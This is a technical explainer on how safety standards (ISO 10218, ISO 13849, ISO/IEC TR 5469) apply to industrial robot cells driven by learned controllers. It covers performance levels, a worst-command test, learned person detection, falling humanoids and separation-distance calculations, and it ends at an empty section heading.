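# Safety assurance for learned controllers in networked industrial robots

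## Industrial robots, learned controllers and what certification covers

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that moves parts or tools in a workplace closed to the public. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), one half of the main international standard on the subject, requires at least three programmable axes; many arms have six. The arms are heavy and fast, and an ordinary one cannot detect a person in its way, so factories long fenced them in. Where people have to come close, a few safety functions replace the fence. These are machine functions whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when somebody steps too near.

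A certified robot cell is usually one in which a few safety functions were built to known standards and checked. The rest of the robot's behaviour traditionally came from a program that an engineer wrote and could replay. In some cells, a trained model now chooses the motion, and nobody can list in advance everything it will do. Cells that used to stand alone also now exchange data with plant networks, suppliers and cloud servers.

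### The parts of a cell

The arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor, a brake and a position sensor at each joint. A motion controller, the computer in the robot's cabinet, turns a desired path into motor commands hundreds of times a second. A tool, usually a gripper, is attached to the end of the arm.

Cameras and force sensors help the robot do its task. Laser scanners and light curtains (rows of light beams across an opening) detect people and send their signals to a separate computer, the safety controller. It runs a small fixed program on duplicated circuits that check each other, and it can halt the arm whatever the motion controller is doing.

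Only part of this equipment is "the robot" in ISO's vocabulary: the arm, its control and the means of programming it. Adding the tool and its sensors makes a robot system. Adding the workpieces, the surrounding machinery and the task program makes a robot application. The application becomes a robot cell once safeguards protect the people around it. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, points out that a cell in this sense needs no fence, since scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can do the protecting. (Nelson Shea is the compliance officer of the robot maker Universal Robots and has chaired an ISO working group on robot safety.)

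In an example cell, a six-axis arm picks metal parts out of a bin and sets them in trays. Fences close three sides, and a worker loads trays at the open fourth side while the arm is running. A laser scanner monitors the floor in front of the opening, and a separate safety controller reads the scanner and can stop the arm. An industrial PC runs the learned controller, a neural network that turns camera images into motion commands. A network link carries images and logs to the model's vendor, who retrains the model and sends back new versions.

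Each element of that cell already exists somewhere. The warehouse robotics company Nomagic (2026) announced learned picking in live operations at the Swiss retailer Brack.Alltron. It says its robots learn from operational data and that new models go into the fleet automatically.

### Programmed motion and learned motion

A technician programs a conventional robot by driving the arm to a series of points, storing them and writing instructions for moving between them. The motion controller calculates the path between the points. A camera may shift the pick point by a few centimetres, but the shape of the movement stays as the technician made it. The integrator (whoever assembles the cell) can therefore run the program slowly, watch all of it and mark out the space the arm sweeps.

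A learned controller computes a policy, a function $a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t)$ from what the robot observes to what it does next. Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, such as camera images and joint positions, $a_t$ is the action, and $\theta$ is the millions or billions of numbers set by training. Nobody programs the robot's path, and it may change slightly or a great deal if a part lies a centimetre further left.

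Engineers can find $\theta$ through imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, people do the task by remote control while a computer records pairs of observation and action, $(o_i, a_i)$. Training then brings the policy's output closer to the human's actions, in the simplest version by minimising $\sum_i \lVert \pi_\theta(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2$. The policy tends to perform well in situations with many similar demonstrations and to be hard to predict elsewhere. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The engineer defines success with a reward function but doesn't specify the movements. The policy tries actions, usually in simulation first, and the reward function scores the results. Training raises the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$, a little below 1, gives earlier rewards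 more weight.

A vision-language-action model is a large learned controller that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. The name describes the model's inputs and outputs, so it can apply to controllers trained by either method. Developers typically pretrain such a model on broad data and then fine-tune it for one job, often by imitation.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt, Meister and colleagues, 2026) describes training a learned controller for a packaging task at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two arms had to pull a transparent bag holding a manual and a cable from a pile of similar bags, then push it into the gap left in a cardboard box so that nothing stuck up and kept the lid from closing. The team started from the pretrained model π0.5. Operators, tracked by a virtual-reality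 headset, steered the arms by hand and recorded 2,535 episodes, about ten hours in all. The first 693 used tidy, thinned-out piles. Another 199 added bags that the robot had to reposition before gripping, and 1,401 used piles as cluttered as those in production. The remaining 242 showed recoveries from mistakes such as a failed grasp. The policy had to reach 70% success before the team moved on to a harder round.

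The final success rate fell short of the team's hopes. The failure percentages listed for the two unconstrained trials imply that at least 13 attempts failed in each, with a bin of 30 bags. In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the contents stayed on top of the product. In 23%, the robot took several bags at once because it failed to find the edges between transparent films. Many failures began with a poor camera view, and some included a failed recovery attempt. The team had also dropped a useful human technique, shaking the bag to settle its contents, because the model has no memory and handles repetitive motions badly.

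Other factory trials, including another at Siemens, have gone better. Siemens (2026) reported that a wheeled humanoid built with tools for simulation and reinforcement learning moved 60 containers an hour at the company's Erlangen electronics factory, with more than eight hours of uptime and over 90% success at picking and placing. AGIBOT (2026), a Chinese robot maker that also uses reinforcement learning, put its machines on tablet production lines alongside human workers. The task closest to the example cell comes from a Google DeepMind pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid running the model Gemini Robotics 2.5 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and set them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, with 96% success. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult,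 according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*.

All these figures measure how often the robot completed its task. A failed pick usually means a dropped or misplaced part, and the arm can still swing through the spot where a worker's head was a second earlier during a successful one. The success rate therefore gives almost no information about injuries, which engineers describe and calculate using different terms and methods.

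### Hazards, stops and performance levels

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. In the example cell, the gripper could crush a hand against the edge of a tray, the arm could strike someone leaning in, and a badly held part could fly out of the opening. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. In a risk assessment, the integrator defines the limits of the machine (its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse), lists the hazards, estimates each risk and decides which risks need reducing. The preferred way to reduce a risk is a safer design, followed by safeguards and then warnings. The integrator then repeats the assessment, because a safeguard can introduce new hazards.

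No standard can supply a complete list of hazards, because the hazards depend partly on what the robot handles. ISO gives the example of a small hot metal bolt, which can be a more dangerous load than a large box of paper tissues.

Many of the safeguards work by stopping the robot. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing the red button when they see trouble. The safety controller triggers a protective stop automatically, for example when the scanner detects a leg, and halts the arm. A normal stop, used at the end of a shift, must not make the gripper drop its load.

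The designer has to specify each safety function in writing before building it. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide by the German accident insurers' association to the standard on safety-related machine controls, lists what the specification must contain. For each function, the designer names the triggering event, the reaction that brings the machine to its safe state, and the required performance level (PL). In the example cell, an entry might give the trigger as a person entering the scanner's zone, the reaction as the arm stopping and staying stopped until someone resets it, and the required level as PL d.

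The performance level, or PL, is a grade from a to e for how reliably a safety function must work. Each grade corresponds to a band of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures of the function per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed. The bands below follow Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*. The right-hand column gives the approximate equivalent in a second grading system, the safety integrity level (SIL). ISO 13849 uses PLs and IEC 62061 uses SILs, but both standards cover the safety of machine controls, according to the German industry association ZVEI.

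| PL | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

PL d therefore allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. This rate is an average over many machines, so it does not guarantee how any single machine will perform.

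IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the default grades for robot applications as PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop. The protective stop has the stricter grade because the worker at the open side depends on it every time she reaches in, perhaps hundreds of times a shift, whereas the emergency stop is a backup that helps only if someone notices the danger in time.

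A protective stop works only if every part of the chain works. If the parts fail independently, their PFH values add up. In an invented example, the scanner contributes 0.8 × 10⁻⁷, the safety controller 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ and the robot's own stopping circuit 2 × 10⁻⁷, for a total of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is inside the band for PL d. The grade also requires a suitable circuit structure with enough self-testing to find hidden faults. Where individual PFH values are unknown, a simplified rule caps the whole chain at the grade of its lowest-graded part, or lower if several parts share that grade.

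A PL measures how dependably a function carries out its specified reaction. The risk assessment covers whether that reaction is the right one. If the integrator has drawn the scanner's zone too small, the robot can stop too late even though the stop function meets PL e.

The factory trials do not show any learned controller performing in this range. A 96% success rate means one failed attempt in 25. Failed picks and dangerous failures are different events, so the ratio of the two figures is not meaningful, but the gap between them is a large part of why designers keep the protective stop out of the neural network.

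### ISO 10218 after the 2025 revision

ISO 13849 applies to all kinds of machines, and ISO 10218 applies to industrial robots. Where the two differ, ISO 10218 takes precedence for machines built to it. ISO published the current version of ISO 10218 in February 2025, the first major revision since 2011. IDEC, which makes safety switches, reports in *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) that experts from more than 20 countries worked on the revision for close to eight years, and that Part 2 is three times as long as before.

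ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) treats the robot as partly completed machinery. A bare arm has no tool or task, so nobody can yet assess the risks of using it. Part 2 covers the completed machine, which consists of the application and the cell. In the example cell, the learned policy does the job that Part 2 assigns to the task program, so it belongs to the application, and a manufacturer's declaration about the arm does not cover it.

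Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), of Italy's public workplace accident insurer INAIL, analyse the change from the final drafts in *New standards for industrial robots*. A Class I robot has moving parts of 10 kg or less, a top speed of 250 mm/s or less, and a maximum force of 50 N or less. These must be physical limits of the arm, so a strong robot that software holds to 250 mm/s stays in Class II. The force limit draws on a University of Mainz study of the pressure at which people begin to feel pain. A force of 50 N over the smallest contact area in the test, 0.5 cm², produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², which is below the pain threshold for every part of the body the researchers examined.

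The standard accepts safety functions at PL b for Class I robots. Class II robots, which include the great majority of industrial robots, generally have to reach PL d. The 2011 edition required a duplicated circuit structure along with PL d. The new edition accepts a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour as an alternative to that structure, so a manufacturer can use a single channel with automatic testing.

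Class I's lighter requirements leave more work to the integrator. Ferraro and colleagues consider an integrator who builds a higher-risk application around a Class I arm. If the arm's own protective stop reaches only PL b, a better stop on the gripper in the same chain cannot raise the whole chain above PL b. The integrator must then add an independent external safety function or find an arm with better circuits. The arm in the example cell avoids this problem because its ordinary picking speeds put it in Class II.

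The new Part 1 also lists more safety functions. Nelson Shea counts more than 20, compared with just a few in 2011, and says much of the revision writes down what careful readers had already inferred. The list includes monitoring of speed limits, limits on stopping time and distance, and an interlock against unexpected restart. For applications, Part 2 assigns each safety function a default grade, and a designer who wants a different one has to justify it with a fuller risk assessment. ISO's table of contents marks the annex containing these grades as normative, so anyone who claims conformity has to follow it, although IBF Solutions calls it informative. Both parts also gained a clause on cybersecurity.

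Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot", although manufacturers have sold "cobots" for years. ISO holds that only an application can be collaborative, because working safely next to people depends on the tool, the workpiece and the task as well as the arm. Even a light, slow arm with rounded edges is dangerous if it holds a knife. A robot can, however, have three capabilities that help make an application safe. Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm slows or stops so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. Under power and force limiting, contact may happen, but speed, mass and force stay low enough to keep it below injury limits. The third capability is hand guiding, in which a person leads the arm directly.

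### Who answers for what

The manufacturer is responsible for the robot under Part 1. It has to provide the safety functions, document their grades, measure how long and how far the arm travels before it stops, and tell the integrator which tests to repeat after a component or software change that could affect safety.

The integrator is responsible for everything that results from combining the components. This includes assessing the risks of the application, choosing and placing the scanner, configuring the safety controller, carrying out the final checks, and providing a handbook that describes the intended use and the limits of motion. This division also makes the integrator responsible for the learned policy, though the integrator may know less about it than anyone else involved.

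The employer runs the cell within that intended use, trains the workers, maintains the safeguards, and has further duties under workplace law. Many employers buy an arm and assemble the cell themselves. Nelson Shea warns that these employers often think Part 2 does not apply to them, although its requirements cover anyone who does the integration.

The role of the vendor who retrains the model is less clear. ISO's introduction mentions suppliers and service providers, such as maintenance firms, and a model vendor could count as either. But a maintenance firm normally restores a machine to its earlier state, while each new model changes how the arm moves.

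### Two assumptions under strain

This division of labour assumes that people can specify a machine's behaviour before it runs. That is still true of the stop in the example cell, where the scanner, safety controller and brakes work as they would beside a conventional robot, but not of the motion. Someone assessing a programmed arm knows where the gripper will be ten seconds into the cycle and what it will be holding. With a learned policy, the integrator cannot be sure that the gripper will be holding one part rather than two, as the Siemens trials showed with bags.

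Much of the risk assessment depends on knowing where a hand could get trapped, how fast the arm travels near the opening, and whether the grip is firm. A protective stop covers only the hazards its designer foresaw. If the policy makes the robot grip a part by its corner and fling it through the open side, the part can hit a worker standing outside the scanner's zone without triggering a stop.

Engineers also assumed that nobody hostile could reach the cell, which was reasonable when reaching it meant walking into the plant. Manufacturers are now working to connect these machines. In its announcement about the humanoid, Siemens argued that even the most sophisticated robot remains an isolated feature unless it exchanges data with production systems in real time. The company's newer products link AI models to machine controllers over the plant network and use production data to retrain the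 models and redeploy them on site, according to Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production*. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so a robot that uses it needs a network connection while it works.

Engineers use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against deliberate attacks. The two need different methods because faults and attackers behave differently. A random fault seldom disables both halves of a duplicated circuit at the same time, and designers rely on this when they calculate the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). An attacker who gains access to the settings can change both halves at once, and can wait until a worker is reaching into the cell. The protective stop's PFH of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ is based on component failure rates, so it would not change if someone used a laptop to shrink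 the scanner's zone.

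## Deciding what the learned controller is responsible for

The first and most consequential choice in designing a cell with a learned controller is whether anyone's safety will depend on the controller's output. If it does, someone has to show how often that output is wrong, as rigorously as for any protective stop, and repeat this after each retraining. Otherwise, a wrong output results in a dropped part or a halted line, and the integrator can base the safety argument on scanners, relays and brakes.

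### Three ways to combine AI and a safety function

The main guidance on this choice is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, wrote it because mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it. A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a cell to it. TR 5469 covers three arrangements.

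The AI can be part of the safety function. The integrator of the example cell might replace the laser scanner with a camera and a neural network trained to recognise people. The arm would then stop only when the neural network detected someone.

A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls. The example cell already works this way, since its scanner and safety controller contain no learned components.

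Engineers can also use AI to develop a safety function, for example by having a language model draft the safety controller's program, which people then review and test. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses AI both to write the rules and to apply them. A language model translates written safety regulations into conditions a computer can check, and duplicated low-cost processors run the perception, computation and control in parallel. The paper calls the result a path toward PL d but does not claim that the prototype achieves it.

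One machine can contain more than one of these arrangements, so the integrator has to place each network separately.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO and IEC classify the AI's role by usage level, from A1 to D. The right-hand column gives example cases for a robot cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the running safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network detects people and triggers the stop |
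| A2 | In the running safety system, without automatic decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the scanner |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model drafts the stop program |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A model suggests test cases for the stop |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A policy keeps pushing the arm against a monitored limit |
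| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and behaviour control | A policy runs on a separate computer that cannot influence the stop |

A second scale, the technology class, describes how well existing methods can assure a technology's safety. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II, but engineers can identify additional requirements and tests to fill the gaps. For Class III, they can't identify enough requirements and tests to do so. A single network usually spans several classes. Its underlying C++ libraries can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely Class II or III.

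Under the two scales, a Class III model has no known route to acceptance at any level from A1 to C. At level D, conventional risk reduction is enough for a model of any class. Level D is also the only level at which a model may continue learning while it operates.

André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the German accident insurers' research institute, criticised both scales while TR 5469 was still a draft. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, they objected that the usage levels don't account for how dangerous the application is. A network that stops a small arm gets the same level as one that stops a large press. They also thought the classes were close to circular, because a technology's class depends on whether functional safety standards can handle it, and TR 5469 was written because those standards did not cover AI. The published text keeps both scales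 but describes explainability, security and the complexity of the surroundings as highly relevant to the classification.

The boundary between levels C and D is also hard to draw in practice. One ISO and IEC example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, meaning how often the safety function has to act. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. They assign it to level D because an independent emergency shutdown, built on conventional logic, closes the valves regardless of the forecast. But the forecast is meant to help operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown. That lowers the demand rate, which looks more like level C by the ISO and IEC example.

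A picking policy can raise the demand rate instead. If the safety controller stops the arm whenever it exceeds a speed limit, a badly retrained policy might trigger that stop hundreds of times a shift. Frequent stops wear the brakes and give a circuit that relies on automatic testing less time to find a fault before the next demand. An integrator who wants to claim level D should choose a stop that can withstand frequent triggering.

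### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning the guidance into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which keeps the same three arrangements. DIN's entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, says it will contain requirements for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. In a robot cell, Part 1 would therefore supplement ISO 13849. Part 2 is guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives worked examples. The project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on April 11, 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

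An integrator who puts AI inside a safety function today therefore has advice but no finished set of requirements. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the requirements, according to BSI. The chip company NVIDIA, which sells hardware for AI-based safety functions, says it leads the work on the draft, TS 22440, as convenor. Industry experts write most such standards, but NVIDIA's commercial interest is relevant when a vendor cites the draft.

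### The worst-command test

A simpler test, which needs no classification, is to assume that the policy sends the worst command the hardware can execute, at the worst moment, and ask whether the remaining safeguards still protect the people nearby. If they do, the policy is outside the safety functions. If they don't, the integrator must either add a safeguard or accept that the policy is part of a safety function, even if no one planned it.

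Motor power, joint range and any limits the safety controller enforces determine what the hardware can execute. The policy's past behavior isn't a reliable limit, even after ten thousand cycles without incident, because the next model may behave differently. A speed cap in the industrial PC's ordinary software isn't reliable either, since a fault that produces a bad command could also remove the cap.

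Suppose the arm in the example cell swings at full speed just as the worker reaches for a tray. The scanner detects her and the safety controller stops the arm. This protects her only if the scanner's zone is deep enough for the highest speed that the hardware or the safety controller permits. An integrator who sized the zone from the speeds in the training demonstrations is unintentionally relying on the policy to stay within those speeds.

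Now suppose the worker is standing a step behind the zone and the arm reaches out through the opening. The zone is empty, so nothing stops the arm from hitting her. The cell needs a mechanical stop, or a safety function that halts the arm before it can reach that far.

The policy could also open the gripper in mid-swing. Ignoring air resistance, a part released at speed $v$ and height $h$ can travel at most

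$$R = \frac{v}{g}\sqrt{v^2 + 2gh}$$

before it hits the floor, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. From a height of 1.2 m, a part moving at 4 m/s can land 2.6 m away, and a part moving at 1 m/s only 0.5 m away. A protective stop is useless once the part is in the air. The integrator can put up a screen, have the safety controller cap the arm's speed near the opening, or block the gripper from opening while the arm is moving fast.

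The gripper is a hazard even when the arm is at rest. If the industrial PC drives it through a separate output, the policy can close the jaws on the worker's fingers during a protective stop. The stop therefore has to freeze the gripper too, without letting it drop the part. When the worker steps back, the policy may already be sending its next motion, so the PC must not be able to reset the stop.

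With only its fences, scanner and protective stop, the example cell fails the test on reach and thrown parts, and perhaps on the gripper. The integrator can fix all of these problems without knowing anything about the learned policy. The result still holds after retraining because it never depended on the old policy. It also holds if an attacker takes over the policy, but not if the attacker can alter the safety controller.

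Under this test, the arm has to run within limits chosen for its worst behaviour, even if its usual behaviour is far better. The test also depends on the integrator thinking of the worst command, which is manageable when the robot handles metal parts in a bin but much harder when it can pick up any tool on a bench.

### The case for learned detection of people

Some designers still want a neural network inside the safety function, and their strongest case is detecting people. A laser scanner typically detects only that something has entered its zone, so it stops the arm for a trolley as readily as for a worker. Needless stops reduce output, and a safeguard that trips too often tempts people to bypass it. A neural network trained on camera images can distinguish a worker from a trolley. NVIDIA also argues that cameras placed around a building cover areas that walls, loads and vehicles hide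 from a robot's own sensors, which allows "fewer slowdowns". Flehmig and colleagues point out that some hazards may show up only in images, which a conventional safety controller might be unable to process reliably.

However, the network needs different amounts of authority to provide richer perception and to reduce stops. To gain from richer perception, the integrator can let either the network or the scanner stop the arm. If the network misses somebody, the scanner still works, so the worker is no worse off than without the network. ISO and IEC put AI used this way at level C because it adds risk reduction and its failure is not critical.

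To avoid needless stops, the network must be able to override the scanner and keep the arm moving when it classifies an object as a trolley. Failing to detect a person then becomes a dangerous failure. A partial compromise is for the network to slow the arm early, so that people trigger the full stop less often, without being able to override the scanner. This recovers some of the lost output, but the arm still stops for every trolley that enters the zone.

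As a rough calculation, suppose the network has full authority, the worker enters the zone 200 times in an eight-hour shift (25 times an hour), and every missed entry counts as a dangerous failure. To stay within PL d's limit of $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour, the network may miss at most $10^{-6}/25 = 4 \times 10^{-8}$ of her entries, or one in 25 million, before counting any hardware faults. Showing such a low miss rate by testing alone would be statistically very difficult.

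Duplicating the computer doesn't protect against the network's mistakes, because if one copy misses a crouching worker, a second copy given the same image will too. TR 5469 discusses combining the outputs of diverse models, which helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. Models trained on similar pictures may all miss, for example, a person whose upper body is hidden behind a box.

The case against AI inside safety functions rests largely on these silent misses. During a miss, the hardware is healthy, no self-test fails, and the output looks like that of an empty floor. Engineers also have no complete written specification of what a person looks like to check the network against. For the example cell, with one worker at one opening, the scanner is sufficient and the extra stops are probably a minor drawback. The case for learned detection is stronger in a busy warehouse, where a scanner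 might stop the robots all day and still miss somebody behind a rack.

### What assessors have examined

In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a system for such places. In its "outside-in" design, fixed cameras watch the work area. NVIDIA's reference case is a warehouse dock where autonomous forklifts load trailers. A neural network called RT-DETR finds people in the video, and tracking software reports when somebody crosses a virtual line or enters a marked region. A program called the Safety Core then decides whether the forklift may enter the trailer. According to NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety*, robots run at full speed or in a high-efficiency mode while no workers are in the region.

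The network's output therefore helps determine whether the forklift may move. If RT-DETR misses a person, the decision program can work correctly and still send the forklift in, unless some other safeguard stops it. The decision program can run on the chip's "safety island", a separate set of processors with its own power and clocks. This protects the decision from many hardware faults, but it doesn't correct missed detections.

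Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is the first company to adopt parts of Halos. It plans to build the IGX Thor computer and the Halos Core operating software into its human detection system. NVIDIA classes this as "inside-out" safety, with the sensors on the robot, so Agility's plan does not involve deploying the outside-in cameras.

The assessments NVIDIA reports are mostly of the hardware and the base software. TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland are German inspection companies.

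| Part | Outside assessment that NVIDIA reports | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Thor chip and Halos Core | TÜV SÜD inspected them against ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard | Up to ASIL D, the highest automotive grade, for the development process; ASIL B for the chip's random hardware faults |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor link | TÜV Rheinland was inspecting their readiness for certification in June 2026 | No certified level given |
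| Trailer-loading application | TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept | None given |
| RT-DETR person detector | None named | None given |
| Agility's human detection | Third-party certification still to come | None given |

In its product brief, NVIDIA calls the chip's handling of random faults "compatible" with SIL 2, and with SIL 3 on the safety island. The hardware may therefore suit a protective stop at PL d, but none of these grades measures how often the detector misses a person.

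The software is also unfinished. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe version 1.3 of the outside-in package as early access, with some features unfit for production. One preview feature monitors the health of the perception software. When it reports a fault, the decision program logs incoming events without acting on them and does not command a safe state. A light curtain, by contrast, is designed to stop the machine if its signal is lost. NVIDIA has not validated the monitor for safety use, and integrators can leave it out. The trailer application is also meant for one forklift at a time. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* warn that with two in the same area, the software may not reliably match a command to the right vehicle.

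Agility will use NVIDIA's inspection lab to prepare Digit for assessment against IEC 61508 (the general functional safety standard), ISO 13849 and TR 5469. The US accreditation body ANAB has accredited the lab, but the lab's inspection comes before final third-party certification and does not replace it.

Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announced a fenceless arm that moves at up to 10 m/s and slows down when something comes near. SGS Fimko, a Finnish certification company, certified it to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with every safety feature at PL d. The certificate is good evidence that a fast arm can have built-in proximity detection at PL d, but not that an assessor has accepted a learned person detector. Although Mantis promotes the arm's "Physical AI", it calls the detection "range-based" and does not say that a trained model performs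 it. Measuring distance requires no learning, and a robot can slow down for anything that comes too close without identifying it.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

Every stop described so far relies on the arm being safe without power, because its brakes hold it in place. But a two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if the safety controller cuts the power.

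The fall can do serious harm. A crude model treats the robot as a rigid, uniform column of height $L$ tipping about its feet. Its potential energy is converted to rotational energy, and the top reaches the floor at $\sqrt{3gL}$. For a height of 1.7 m, this is about 7 m/s, or 28 times the 250 mm/s limit for a Class I arm. A real robot would partly crumple and might land more slowly.

If a trained policy balances the robot, the worst-command test has no good outcome. The policy can throw the robot at a bystander, and cutting the power may drop it on the same person. A protective stop that keeps the robot standing needs the policy to keep working, so the policy becomes part of the safety function, at level A1. If the policy is Class III, TR 5469 offers no known way to make that acceptable.

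Designers can try to make safety independent of the policy again. A conventional backup controller could take over and lower the robot to a crouch before the power goes off, but this takes time and may not work in mid-stride or with a heavy load. A base with enough wheels to stand unpowered removes the balance problem. Otherwise the integrator can keep people beyond the distance the robot could fall, which restores something like the fence.

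No published standard covers these machines in industry. According to a proposal, published by BSI, for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the service-robot standard excludes industrial sites. Some facilities already use such robots, according to the same proposal. IEEE (2025) warned in a report on humanoids that without dedicated standards the market would either stagnate or go ahead without adequate safety assurance.

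ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation. The standard covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Its scope does not distinguish between hand-written and learned balance controllers, so anyone applying it may still need TS 22440 for the learned part.

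In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin of the US trade group A3 said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the draft ISO standard. Franklin named falling after a loss of power as one of the new hazards and expected publication around May 2028. The draft still has to pass an ISO-wide vote and final approval, which Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* lists as later steps. DIN records a parallel European version, begun in January 2026. Part 1 covers only the robot, and ISO will develop a separate Part 2 on integrating such robots into applications.

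## Setting limits that hold whatever the controller commands

When the policy is kept outside the safety functions, the integrator must still choose limits for the safeguards around it. The two most important are the minimum distance between a person and the moving arm, and the arm's maximum speed when it could touch someone. The safety controller can enforce both without predicting what the policy will do next.

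The formulas come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people. ISO moved most of it into ISO 10218-2 in 2025. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues compared the texts in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). The separation formula is now in a binding annex, while the force and pressure limits are in an informative annex that the main text refers to.

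### How far away a person must be

Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm must stop before anybody can reach it. In the worst case, the worker and the arm move straight towards each other. The required distance is the sum of everything that can close the gap before the arm stops.

The worker keeps walking at speed $v_h$ while the system reacts, for a time $T_r$, and while the arm brakes, for a time $T_s$, so she covers $v_h(T_r + T_s)$. If no sensor measures her speed, the integrator assumes 1.6 m/s, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). The arm also continues at its speed $v_r$ during the reaction time, because the stop command has not yet reached the brakes, adding $v_r T_r$. Braking adds the stopping distance $S_s$, which is $v_r T_s/2$ if the arm slows at a constant rate.

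The remaining terms are allowances. $C$ is how far a hand or foot can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The separation distance is then

$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

For the example cell, we assume an arm speed of 1.0 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, and a stopping time of 0.3 s. The right-hand column adds 0.2 s to the reaction time for a camera that detects people and is connected over the plant network.

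| Contribution | Scanner wired to the safety controller | Camera on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m | 1.6 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.96 m |
| Arm's travel during reaction | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 m |
| Arm's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.26 m | 0.26 m |
| Total | 1.15 m | 1.67 m |

Most of the 0.26 m is the intrusion allowance, $C$. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives it for light-beam sensors as $C = 8(d - 14)$, where $d$ is the sensor's detection capacity (the smallest object it reliably detects) in millimetres. A 40 mm sensor gives 208 mm, which leaves about 50 mm for position errors. This formula suits an upright field that can detect a hand. A scanner that sweeps only the floor detects the worker's legs, and her hands may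 be most of a metre ahead of them, so it needs a much larger allowance. The example therefore assumes an upright field as well as the floor field.

Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) found a similar distance in a laboratory test, reported in *Safe physical HRI*. They applied the formula to a KUKA arm, also moving at 1 m/s with a reaction time of 0.1 s. The arm took 0.43 s to stop, and the total was 1.17 m with almost nothing added for allowances.

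### Network delay as a safety quantity

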